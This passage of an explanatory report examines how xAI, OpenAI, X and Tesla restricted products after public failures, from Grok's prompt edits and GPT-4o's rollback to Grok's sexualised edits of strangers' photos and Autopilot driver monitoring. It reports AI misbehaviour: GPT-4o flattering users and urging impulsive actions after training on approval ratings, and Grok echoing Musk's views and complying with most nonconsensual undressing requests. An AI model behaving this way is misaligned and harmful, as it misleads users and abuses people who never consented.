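It remains unclear which edit to the prompt caused the problem. On the Tuesday, xAI visibly removed the line about well-substantiated claims, but it later blamed different wording. The independent AI researcher Simon Willison (2025) pointed out that the line about offending people who are politically correct does not appear in the history of Grok's published prompts, which xAI had started releasing after an earlier incident so that the public could see Grok's instructions. The company had the logs and ran the experiments, and its account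 fits the timing, since the problem peaked within hours of the late-night update. But blaming old code is also less embarrassing for xAI than blaming an instruction somebody had just written on purpose, and outsiders cannot check the company's account.

The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok 4, which xAI released that same week, still had permission in its prompt to make politically incorrect statements if they were well supported. xAI may have concluded that this line was harmless, or it may have corrected the old product and forgotten the new one.

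xAI deleted the outdated instructions, rewrote the surrounding code and tested Grok on simulations of the posts that had set it off. Grok 4 was in trouble within days all the same. When users asked for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web, found the viral "MechaHitler" meme and gave that as the answer. The publicity about the first failure had become raw material for another one. Grok 4 also looked up Musk's opinions when people asked what it thought about controversial subjects.

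xAI answered with more prompt edits, on 13 and 15 July, and told Grok to rely on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The company also wrote that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". That amounts to an admission that the prompt could suppress this behaviour but was not the source of it.

The speed of a prompt edit is also a weakness, because one person can break a chatbot as quickly as repair it unless somebody else has to approve the change. In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa after what xAI called an unauthorised modification of the prompt. The company restored the earlier version, and The Decoder notes that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February.

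### Rollbacks: GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too much. It praised virtually any idea, according to VentureBeat (2025), and users reported that it supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI acknowledged that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. People got these replies in ordinary conversations, without having to trick the model.

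According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company watched early usage for two days and decided by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that by Tuesday Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced that the rollback was complete for free users.

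A rollback works even before anyone understands the fault, because the company only needs to know that the old version did not behave this way, or not as badly. But it also removes everything else in the update. OpenAI had meant this update to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations) and fresher data, and it had to give up all of those changes to get rid of the flattery.

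The fault arose in the last stage of training, in which the model writes responses to prompts and OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The company then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. Each of OpenAI's changes had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

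Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new model while the rest kept the old one, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in its tone and style, but none explicitly named sycophancy. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, although the company had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the evaluations and the A/B test despite the testers' concerns, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

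The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting excessive flattery. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, all of which measure whether people like the answers they get. OpenAI had just trained the model partly on the same kind of approval, so a good result was to be expected. Someone who compares two answers may prefer the more flattering one and still object when every answer is flattering. Screenshots probably helped reveal the problem because the people who saw them were not the ones being flattered, and absurd praise is easier to recognise when it is for someone else's business plan.

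It is less certain than in Grok's case that the public posts caused the rollback. OpenAI attributed its decision to "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback", but did not separate complaints on social media from thumbs-down clicks. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the first of its two explanations, it thanked everyone who had "spoken up about this". The company already knew of its testers' doubts when it released the update, so something after the release must have persuaded it to reverse the decision, and users' reaction is the obvious candidate. Private feedback alone might have led to the same decision, perhaps more slowly.

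Publicity more clearly affected how much OpenAI explained. Willison found the first post rather thin and thought it was more notable that the company had published one at all. Several journalists had already contacted him about the story. The second post, on 2 May, gave far more detail about the training and the tests.

OpenAI also said it would now treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good. It was adding sycophancy tests to its release checks and promised to give more weight to the impressions of people who had talked to the model. Some updates would first go to volunteers in an "alpha" phase. The company had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It promised to announce even small updates from then on, along with their known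 limitations.

These were OpenAI's own promises, written a week after the failure, but they address the actual mistake, which was to trust favourable statistics over informed concerns. The rollback did not correct that mistake. It also did not produce a model free of sycophancy, since OpenAI had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while" before the update. Some users were attached enough to GPT-4o to demand its return when OpenAI replaced it that August.

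### Speed, breadth and the underlying cause

| Restriction | Speed | Breadth | Underlying cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's conversation cap | About ten days after launch | Every conversation that would have passed five turns | Untouched by the cap; Microsoft worked on it separately |
| Grok's prompt edits | About 16 hours from the faulty update to the shutdown of replies | Every reply on X | Removed, if xAI's account is right; Grok 4 had other faults |
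| GPT-4o's rollback | About three days to the prompt edit and five to the full rollback | Every user, and every other change in the update | Faulty version withdrawn; changes to release checks promised |

The companies responded at different speeds mostly because some took longer to notice a problem and decide what to do. Microsoft could have imposed a cap on the first day, and OpenAI needed only one night to edit its prompt once it decided to act. xAI had the least time to respond because Grok's replies were public. Flattering ChatGPT conversations stayed private unless users posted them, so OpenAI had to infer a service-wide problem from ratings, usage and complaints.

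A cap on conversation length applies regardless of content. It ends a long, harmless conversation about holiday plans at the same point as one containing a declaration of love, but does not affect short conversations. Prompt edits and rollbacks affect all users, including those who never saw the bad behaviour. A rollback restores a version that the company has already observed in use, while a new prompt may have new side effects. Removing a recently added line is safer than writing a new one because it is a small rollback.

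A restriction works best when it acts on the cause of the fault, however deep in the system that is. If xAI's account is right, a few lines of instructions caused the worst of Grok's behaviour in July, and deleting them was a better remedy than retraining would have been. Editing the prompt suited Grok 4 less well, because no line in its prompt had told it to consult Musk's opinions. Bing's confusion came from the way the software assembled the conversation, which the tags addressed, while the cap could only keep users away from the problem.

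All three companies edited their prompts at some stage. Microsoft rewrote Bing's prompt before it allowed longer conversations, and OpenAI used an edit as a stopgap the night before its rollback. Prompt edits are probably the most common response to a viral post about a chatbot, because they take so little work.

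## Restrictions on image and video generators

Image generators can harm people who have never used them, whereas a chatbot that flatters or misleads usually harms the person using it. This is because a user may give an image generator a photograph of somebody else. Complaints therefore often come from people who are not customers, while many customers like the product as it is. X faced this situation in January 2026. After users found that Grok would undress strangers in photographs, the company restricted the function twice in less than a week.

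### How the requests spread

To have a picture altered, a user replied to the post that contained it, tagged Grok's account and described the change. Grok then published the new picture on X, where anyone, including the person in the photograph, could see it. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies were to someone else's post. At least a quarter of the 50,000 posts asked for an image.

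Grok had produced adult material before. According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a follow-up to Bouchaud's report, xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" on Grok's website in August 2025, and requests on X to undress people increased throughout December. CNN reported, according to the online publication Indicator, that Musk, the company's owner, had complained at a meeting about the restrictions on Grok's image and video generation shortly before this wave of abuse led the public to demand more of them.

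On 31 December Musk posted a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok's account published more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an investigation for The New York Times, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) trace this surge to Musk's posts on 31 December. The bikini picture was harmless in itself, since Musk was its subject and chose to post it, but it showed a very large audience what they could ask for. AI Forensics stresses that nobody had to trick Grok into complying, so anyone who saw a simple request succeed could copy it.

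X's leaders were slow to treat this as a fault in the product. On 3 January Musk warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would suffer the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Three days later Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced that a surge of traffic had produced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. Meanwhile, many victims said that X had not answered their reports and that the pictures were still online (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*).

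### Counting the images

In four counts published between 5 and 22 January, sexualised pictures made up a large part of Grok's output, but the counts measured different things.

| Who counted | Period | Images examined | Sexualised share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | 53% (people in minimal attire) |
| Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher | 24 hours in early January | One day's posts | 85% |
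| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | At least 41% (women only) |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | 65% |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, produced the most quoted totals, which it estimated from a random sample of 20,000 out of about 4.6 million images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the figures. In the sample, 12,995 images were sexualised, and 101 of those probably showed children. Scaled up, these counts give estimated totals of 3,002,712 and 23,338.

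Those totals are much less exact than they look. With a sample of this size, the larger one could be off by about 30,000 in either direction by chance alone. The estimate for children rests on only 101 pictures, so allowing for chance, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Classification errors add to this uncertainty. Red Hot Cyber, a cybersecurity site, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini classified each image by whether it was photorealistic and sexualised and by how old the person looked. If the model had wrongly flagged one harmless image in 1,000 as a sexualised child, about 20 of the 101 would be mistakes. According to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, a spokesperson for the Center said the sample was manually reviewed, which should have caught many such errors.

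The Center's definition of "sexualised" has a larger effect on its estimate of three million sexualised images. It counted a picture if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Musk's own bikini picture would have met the definition. The Center did not assess whether the people shown had consented, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* points out. The number of images that abused somebody must therefore be smaller than three million, though nobody knows by how much.

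Conger and colleagues applied a narrower test to many more pictures. One AI model picked out images containing women, another judged whether those were sexual, and the reporters checked a selection by hand. They found 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days, which they call a conservative estimate. The newspaper used a different method from the Center and also found well over a million, which is useful support because the Center is a campaigning group that Musk sued in 2023 (a court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January).

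Oh's count is harder to reconcile with the others. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that she found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. If that was 85% of everything Grok posted, the day's total was about 190,000 images, well under half the daily average in the Times's data. Either she picked a quiet day or her method missed many posts.

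Bouchaud's sample, which he did not claim was exhaustive, comes mostly from before the surge. He used Google's Gemini to describe each image and confirmed the proportions by checking 100 himself. Women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire. About 2% of the images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, clothed or not. He went through that group by hand and found 30 pictures of young women or girls in minimal attire. That is a smaller share than the Center's 101 in 20,000, but the periods and definitions differ, and both figures depend on guessing age from a picture.

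### The limit to paying users

On 9 January, X stopped Grok's account from making or editing pictures for users who did not pay. (Conger and colleagues give the date as 8 January, probably because of the time difference.) The change did not restrict what paying users could make, and a subscriber could still get a picture of a stranger in a bikini that day.

According to the German broadcaster DW, X said the restriction was meant to prevent anonymous users from abusing the tool. Subscribers have given the company payment details, so in theory it can identify them. Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, told Nolan that users can easily avoid this by using false details and temporary payment methods. He also objected that identifying an offender helps only after the picture has been made.

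The paywall significantly reduced the number of images, according to Conger and colleagues. AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22% of the images before the change and nearly all of them afterwards. If those users had continued at the same rate and nobody new had subscribed, output would have fallen by 78%. By the Times's figures, Grok would still have been posting more than 100,000 images a day, about three times as many as before Musk's bikini picture.

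Critics said X was now selling access to abuse. The British prime minister's spokesperson said the change turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service". Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, called it "a money grab". Users had made explicit pictures of her, including some that she said depicted her as a minor. She told Nolan that many of the accounts responsible were already verified, so the change did not affect them.

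The criticism fairly describes the new rule. X had decided that the function was dangerous enough to withhold from most of its users, but let subscribers keep it. St. Clair had been paying $8 a month for her subscription. It is less clear that X hoped to profit from abusers, because Grok's website went on producing far more graphic material for free, as Futurism (2026) noted, citing WIRED. The free website also undermines X's own argument, since an anonymous user who lost access on X could use the website instead.

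### The clothing rule and the regional blocks

X announced wider measures on the evening of Wednesday 14 January. Its safety team wrote that Grok's account would no longer edit "images of real people in revealing clothing", such as bikinis. Read literally, that could mean pictures of people already wearing bikinis. Campaign Asia's *X removes Grok undressing feature following backlash* quotes a clearer explanation from Jonathan Lewis, X's managing director in the United Kingdom, who said the measure was aimed at users who chose "to put people in bikinis". The measure also applied to subscribers.

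A rule like this changes what the product will make for every user. A company can enforce it by filtering either the requests or the finished pictures. Filtering the pictures has the advantage of not depending on the user's wording. X mentioned only "technological measures", so outsiders don't know whether it filtered requests, pictures or both.

AI Forensics found that about half of the images in its first sample showed people in minimal attire, and that the share had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January. A paywall alone would have this effect only if subscribers asked for such pictures much less often than everyone else, and St. Clair's experience suggests they did not. X therefore seems to have tightened its restrictions in some other way before its announcement. If demand and subscribers' habits had stayed the same, the paywall and this other change together would have cut the number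 of these pictures on Grok's public account by roughly 96%. AI Forensics does not give the size of its second sample in the follow-up, which makes this estimate less certain.

The rule also applied only to particular clothes. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now largely ignored requests to dress women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. TechSpot (2026) mentions reports that users could easily bypass the limit.

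In the announcement, X also said it would block all users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing in places where such images were illegal. The regional blocks covered both Grok's public account and the Grok tab inside X, for which the company had set different rules, as Gizmodo explains. According to Campaign Asia, a further update extended the blocks to the separate Grok app in countries where the editing was illegal, which would include the United Kingdom "if the planned law goes ahead".

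That condition mattered because creating an intimate image without consent, or asking for one, became unlawful in Britain only on 6 February, although sharing one was already a crime. X did not say which other jurisdictions it meant. A regional block also depends on where the requester is, so a British block does not protect a woman in London if the man editing her photograph lives in a country without such a law.

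### What testers found

Reuters ran the most systematic published test of these limits, reported in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters in Britain and the United States gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed. They asked for images of the person in a sexually provocative or humiliating pose, and said that the subject had not agreed. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had said that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade them.

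The reporters tried again on 27 and 28 January, and Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests. That was 67%, down from 82%, but with so few prompts the difference could easily be due to chance. X and xAI did not say whether they had changed anything between the two tests. When Grok failed to comply, the reason was often unclear. Sometimes it returned an error or a picture of a different person, and it rejected the request as inappropriate in only seven cases.

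Reuters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all of them declined, so the industry evidently had the technical means to refuse such requests. But these prompts were unusually easy to refuse because the user stated that the subject had not consented, which a real abuser has no reason to mention.

Reuters found that the public account was no longer producing images in such large numbers, so the high rates of compliance apply to the chatbot that people used in private. WIRED's *Elon Musk's Grok 'Undressing' Problem Isn't Fixed* describes a similar gap between Grok's website and X. Using free accounts on the website in Britain and the United States, WIRED's reporters removed the clothing from two pictures of men. Bouchaud told them that his team could generate nudity on the website "in ways that Grok on X cannot". Other users said that the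 site now refused things it had once allowed, so xAI may have been tightening its restrictions unevenly.

AI Forensics also analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok. The overwhelming majority of the material contained nudity or sexual activity. On 19 January it was still finding images and videos of people it suspected were minors, made with xAI's generator, Grok Imagine. It reported the images and videos to the French authorities.

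Stopping a generator does not delete the pictures it has already published. According to South West Londoner, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X on 15 January.

These tests show fairly clearly that in January X greatly reduced the public display of sexualised edits, but users could still make them in private. The tests are poor evidence about Grok today, because the last was on 28 January.

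### Public anger and government pressure

Publicity and official action grew together, so it is hard to say which of them moved X. The sequence gives some help.

| Date | Pressure from outside | X, xAI and Musk |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December | Requests to undress people already common | Musk posts his bikini picture |
| 2–3 January | France opens an investigation | Musk warns users about illegal content |
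| 5 January | British regulator contacts X; AI Forensics publishes its first analysis | No new limit |
| 8 January | European Commission orders X to keep its records on Grok | No new limit, or the paywall (accounts differ) |
| 9 January | British regulator's deadline for an explanation | Paywall in force |
| 12 January | Britain opens a formal investigation; Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok | No new limit |
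| 14 January | California opens an investigation | Clothing rule and regional blocks announced |
| 26 January | European Commission opens a formal investigation | No new limit announced |

Ofcom, the British regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act, gave X until Friday 9 January to explain what it had done to protect people in the United Kingdom (Ofcom, 2026). Having to list its steps gave X a strong reason to take some, although Ofcom had not ordered it to restrict anything. The paywall was in place by that day.

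Public anger was also intense by then, so the timing of the paywall is weak evidence that legal pressure prompted it. The regional blocks are stronger evidence. X applied them only where the law prohibited the pictures. People were angry about the pictures everywhere, so a company responding only to that anger would have had no reason to limit the blocks to certain countries. X announced them two days after Ofcom opened an investigation that could end in a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, and after two countries had cut off access to Grok entirely.

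City AM's *Liz Kendall welcomes X's Grok changes as Ofcom probe continues* reports that Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, credited the Online Safety Act with giving the government "the tools to hold X to account". She had an interest in saying so, but X's commercial incentives make her account plausible. OpenAI withdrew its flattering model when its users complained, whereas many of X's users were enjoying the function and traffic was at a record high. The people who objected had less leverage over the company, at least until governments took up their case.

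Commercial pressure may also have contributed. By 9 January three US senators had urged Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Removal from both stores would have been very costly, but neither Apple nor Google is known to have threatened it.

The law may also explain what X did not restrict. Ofcom can act on illegal pictures that users share on a social network, but in February it said it could not investigate illegal images made by the standalone Grok service (Ofcom, 2026). The Act does not generally cover pictures that a chatbot makes in private without searching the internet. AI Forensics describes a similar gap in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act applied to X but not to Grok's website and apps. X imposed its strictest limits on the part of the product that regulators could regulate. That part was also the most visible, so a company worried only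 about its reputation might have made the same choice.

Users' complaints still mattered because officials learned of the problem through them. Ofcom opened its case after what it called widespread reports, and French prosecutors acted after two members of parliament raised the matter. Most likely, publicity prompted the governments to act, and they then won more concessions from X than publicity had.

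### The investigations in December 2026

No regulator has yet ruled on what happened in January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, lists the case as open but now limited to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had also been examining whether children could see pornography on X. It discovered that accounts that had not proved their age could see some age-restricted material, and X fixed this immediately when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set that part of the case aside without making a finding. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

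The European Commission has not decided its case either. It is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to do this in advance. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

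Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X's service or a system related to it, so X should have included it when it assessed risks. If she is right, X was already legally required to look for the risk that the viral pictures exposed. She also cites internal documents, first reported by The Washington Post, which suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

### Rules about clothes and rules about consent

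X's January rule covered revealing clothing such as bikinis, but the victims' main complaint was that nobody had asked for their consent. People can also use edited images to humiliate someone without putting them in revealing clothing. AI Forensics gives the example of removing a Muslim woman's hijab, and Bouchaud found that Grok had put a teenager in an SS uniform at a user's request. A filter that checks only for bare skin could miss such pictures.

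A company could instead protect particular people, for example by refusing to depict anyone who has complained or whose name is on a list. This suits celebrities, because a model can recognise them and their agents watch for misuse. It would have done little in January, when public figures appeared in only 6% of the images that Bouchaud collected. Most of the rest probably showed ordinary users or minor influencers, and ordinary people don't know they need to be on a list until they see an image of themselves.

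A consent rule reverses the default, so the generator refuses to alter a real person's photograph unless that person has agreed. Critics of Meta's Muse Image asked for a similar opt-in rule. Software cannot determine from a photograph whether someone has consented, and a user can lie about it. But X did have a useful clue, because nearly all the replies that tagged Grok came from someone other than the original poster. If Grok had refused to edit people in pictures that the requester had not posted, it would have stopped the most common form of the abuse without having to judge whether anyone's clothing was too revealing.

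Even that rule would not always protect the person in a picture, because someone else may have posted it. A user could upload a stranger's photograph as his own post. The rule would also block jokes about politicians and harmless edits of a friend's holiday photograph. A clothing rule restricts ordinary users less, which may be why X preferred it.

European law now includes a narrow consent rule. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI-generated sexual and intimate content made without consent, as well as child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Providers may not put a system on the European market without adequate safeguards against this material, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). This requirement applies before anyone has posted a demonstration,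 whether or not the pictures appear on a social network.

The EU's ban on AI nudification tools may still miss much of what Grok produced. According to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026), it covers depictions of an identifiable person's intimate body parts and sexually explicit acts. X's users had often asked for pictures of women in bikinis, which may show neither. Enforcement is also incomplete. In the week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for applying it.

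## Restrictions on driver assistance

In January 2016, two months before Microsoft launched Tay, Tesla restricted its driver assistance because of videos that owners had posted. Owners have kept posting such videos for more than ten years, so researchers can compare how Tesla responded to similar misuse at different times. Harm is also easier to trace than with a chatbot, because a crash leaves physical evidence and often a data log that regulators can demand.

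### The speed cap of January 2016

Tesla released Autopilot on 14 October 2015 as a software update for its Model S. Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, but the driver has to keep watching the road. Some owners immediately took their hands off the wheel to see how far the car would go. A week after the release, MIT Technology Review's *Drivers Push Tesla's Autopilot Beyond Its Abilities* (2015) described the resulting videos of near-accidents. One driver admitted that he had ignored warnings until his car swerved over the double yellow line towards an oncoming vehicle. He wrote that he had prevented a head-on collision only by jerking the wheel back.

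A Tesla spokesperson told the magazine that release notes, emails and the owner's manual explained what Autopilot could do. Alain Kornhauser, who directs Princeton's transportation program, replied in effect that this was not enough, because drivers don't necessarily know when the system can no longer handle the conditions.

On a call about Tesla's third-quarter results, chief executive Elon Musk said there had been "some fairly crazy videos on YouTube". He promised more constraints on when drivers could activate Autopilot, according to Electrek's *Tesla starts testing software v7.1 with an updated UI*. The update came on 10 January. It limited Autopilot to 5 mph over the speed limit on residential roads and roads without a centre divider, according to Reuters' *Tesla Puts Curbs on Hands-Free Cars* (2016).

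Tesla had first tested a rule that capped Autosteer at 45 mph on single-lane roads. The final rule was looser on a country road with a 60 mph limit, where it allowed 65 mph, but stricter on a street with a 25 mph limit, where it allowed only 30 mph.

Musk had talked about when drivers could activate Autopilot, but the cap limited how fast it could go. A year later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car-safety regulator, found in *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) that drivers could still use Autopilot on any type of road. The driver who crossed the yellow line could have done so again at a legal speed. The update that introduced the cap also let owners park the car while standing outside it, so Tesla was adding automation while restricting it.

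Even so, this is one of the clearest recorded cases of a company restricting a product in response to user videos. Musk cited the videos as the reason and promised a restriction, which Tesla released within 13 weeks of the launch.

### What the steering wheel and the camera detect

A speed cap does not make a driver pay attention. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the car's driver. NHTSA calculated that the truck should have been visible for at least seven seconds, but the driver neither braked nor steered.

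Carmakers use driver monitoring to catch this kind of inattention. Tesla's system measured torque, the small turning forces that a driver's hands put on the steering wheel, and detected use of the turn signal or the speed control. If it detected none of these for a period that depended on the speed, the road and the traffic, it displayed a message. A chime followed after 15 seconds and a louder one after another ten. If the driver still did nothing for five seconds, the car gradually slowed in its lane.

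A driver could ignore the alerts for 30 seconds before the car intervened, and at 70 mph a car travels more than half a mile in that time. In Florida, the crash could have happened before the first chime even if the first message had appeared when the truck came into view.

In September 2016 Tesla changed the timing of the alerts and added a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive if the driver failed to respond adequately. NHTSA was then investigating the fatal Florida crash, so the death and the investigation probably explain this change better than any video does. The agency closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. It noted that Tesla's engineers had considered that a driver might fall asleep, and it was satisfied with how they had addressed this.

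Torque on the steering wheel is only indirect evidence of attention. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone, and an alert driver with a light grip may get a warning. Ensar Becic, a human-performance expert at the National Transportation Safety Board, told its board that torque "is a poor surrogate measure" for monitoring drivers, KQED reported. The board had sent six carmakers recommendations on the problem in 2017, and its chairman said only Tesla had not responded.

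Owners also found and published ways to satisfy the sensor without paying attention. At a Senate hearing in November 2019, Senator Ed Markey complained that drivers could learn the trick from YouTube. He also cited a local news story about a driver who had slept through 14 miles on Autopilot (Claims Journal, 2019). The acting head of NHTSA said the agency would be in touch with Tesla. Electrek's *Tesla is under pressure by Senator over Autopilot claims* adds that a senator asked Tesla to deactivate Autopilot, and that Tesla had been increasing the number of alerts since the release. The company evidently knew that drivers were not paying attention, but more alerts from the same sensor could do little to stop people who had learned to fool it.

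The question came up again in April 2021, after a fatal crash in which police at first believed nobody had been in the driver's seat. In a letter to NHTSA, published by Senator Blumenthal's office, senators called it the 28th Tesla crash the agency was investigating. They also noted that reports about the crash conflicted, so it is poor evidence of what Autopilot would allow.

By September 2022 Tesla was also monitoring drivers with a camera inside the car. Its cars now track the driver's eyes and head as well as steering input, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026). Unlike a torque sensor, a camera can detect a driver who is holding the wheel but looking at a phone. But it needs a clear view of the driver's face, which some owners block. It also can't detect whether a driver who is facing the road is paying attention to it.

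*Video Shows Tesla Driver Asleep While Using Autopilot* (Hope, 2022) describes a 20-second clip from an Ontario highway of a man reclining in the driver's seat with his eyes closed and no hands on the wheel. The clip is too short to show whether the monitoring eventually worked, although the camera seemed to be failing. Under the alert timings that NHTSA described in 2017, a driver could have slept for 20 seconds before the car began to slow.

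### The recall of December 2023

Tesla's largest restriction came from crash investigations. NHTSA opened an inquiry after Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles and other obstacles at the scenes of earlier incidents. It eventually reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use, and published the results in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

The agency excluded many of the 956 crashes, for instance because another vehicle was at fault or because Autopilot had not been fully engaged. That left 467 crashes of three types. In 211, the front of the Tesla struck something in its path, and these crashes killed 14 people. In 145, the car lost its grip on a slippery road. In the other 111, the driver seems to have accidentally cancelled Autosteer by moving the wheel, while cruise control stayed on.

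NHTSA had enough data on 109 of the frontal crashes to work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten. Where investigators could establish how drivers reacted, 82% braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

These drivers had crashed despite meeting Tesla's own monitoring criteria. The fault therefore lay more with Tesla's criteria for attentiveness than with people who cheated the system. NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other carmakers' products and called Tesla an "industry outlier" because it combined weak monitoring with a system that drivers could use almost anywhere.

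NHTSA presented its concerns to Tesla in meetings that began on 16 October 2023. On 12 December Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars, nearly all the vehicles it had sold in the United States. AP (2023) reported that regulators had pressured the company into it. The recall was a software update, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the update's five parts.

| Problem | What Tesla changed | Limits of the change |
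|---|---|---|
| Drivers cancel Autosteer without noticing | An optional setting in which steering by hand switches off the cruise control too | Off by default in cars already sold; drivers could change it while driving |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and signs | No type of road blocked |
| Drivers stop paying attention just after switching it on | More monitoring in the first moments | Tesla later altered the sensitivity |
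| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five strikeouts | Each strikeout takes three strikes |
| Alerts are hard to see | Larger text, higher on the screen | Two models only |

AP said that the fix would limit where Autopilot could operate, but the list contains no restriction that strong. The suspension is also milder than it sounds, since a driver could collect nine or 15 strikes before losing Autopilot for a week.

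The recall restricted the behaviour that the videos had been showing since 2015. It is not a reactive restriction in the strict sense, because NHTSA built its case on crash data and did not need users' posts.

### Crashes after the recall

Four months later NHTSA opened a second inquiry to check whether the recall had worked. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) counts 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal, six happened on slippery roads and five followed an accidental override, so all three types had recurred.

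Twenty crashes do not prove that the update failed, since no warning system prevents every crash. The monthly rate was also lower than before. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of these types in the year to August 2023, or roughly 17 a month, while 20 in four and a half months is between four and five a month. This does not establish a fall of three-quarters, because NHTSA called its count preliminary and many cars did not have the update for the whole period. Tesla had also released separate updates to reduce crashes on slippery roads and in turn lanes, which may explain some of the difference.

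In NHTSA's own test, which is more informative, engineers obscured the camera and could not find any difference in when the warnings began between the old software and the recall update. The recall therefore seems to have had the least effect on the drivers who were trying hardest to avoid supervision, although they could still face the new suspension.

Measuring the update's effect properly requires crash rates per mile on Autopilot with and without it. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage in both conditions, and for each car's strikes, strikeouts and suspensions. It could fine the company up to $135.8 million for not answering by 1 July 2024, according to NBC DFW. Tesla answered that day and requested confidentiality for the entire response, so there is no public version (NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024)).

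Only Tesla and NHTSA have the data that could settle whether the largest restriction in this field reduced crashes. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion, and it is unclear whether the inquiry is still active. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars as having received the update by the end of 2025, or 98.8% of those recalled, but this figure does not measure whether drivers became more attentive.

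### The sleeping drivers of 2026

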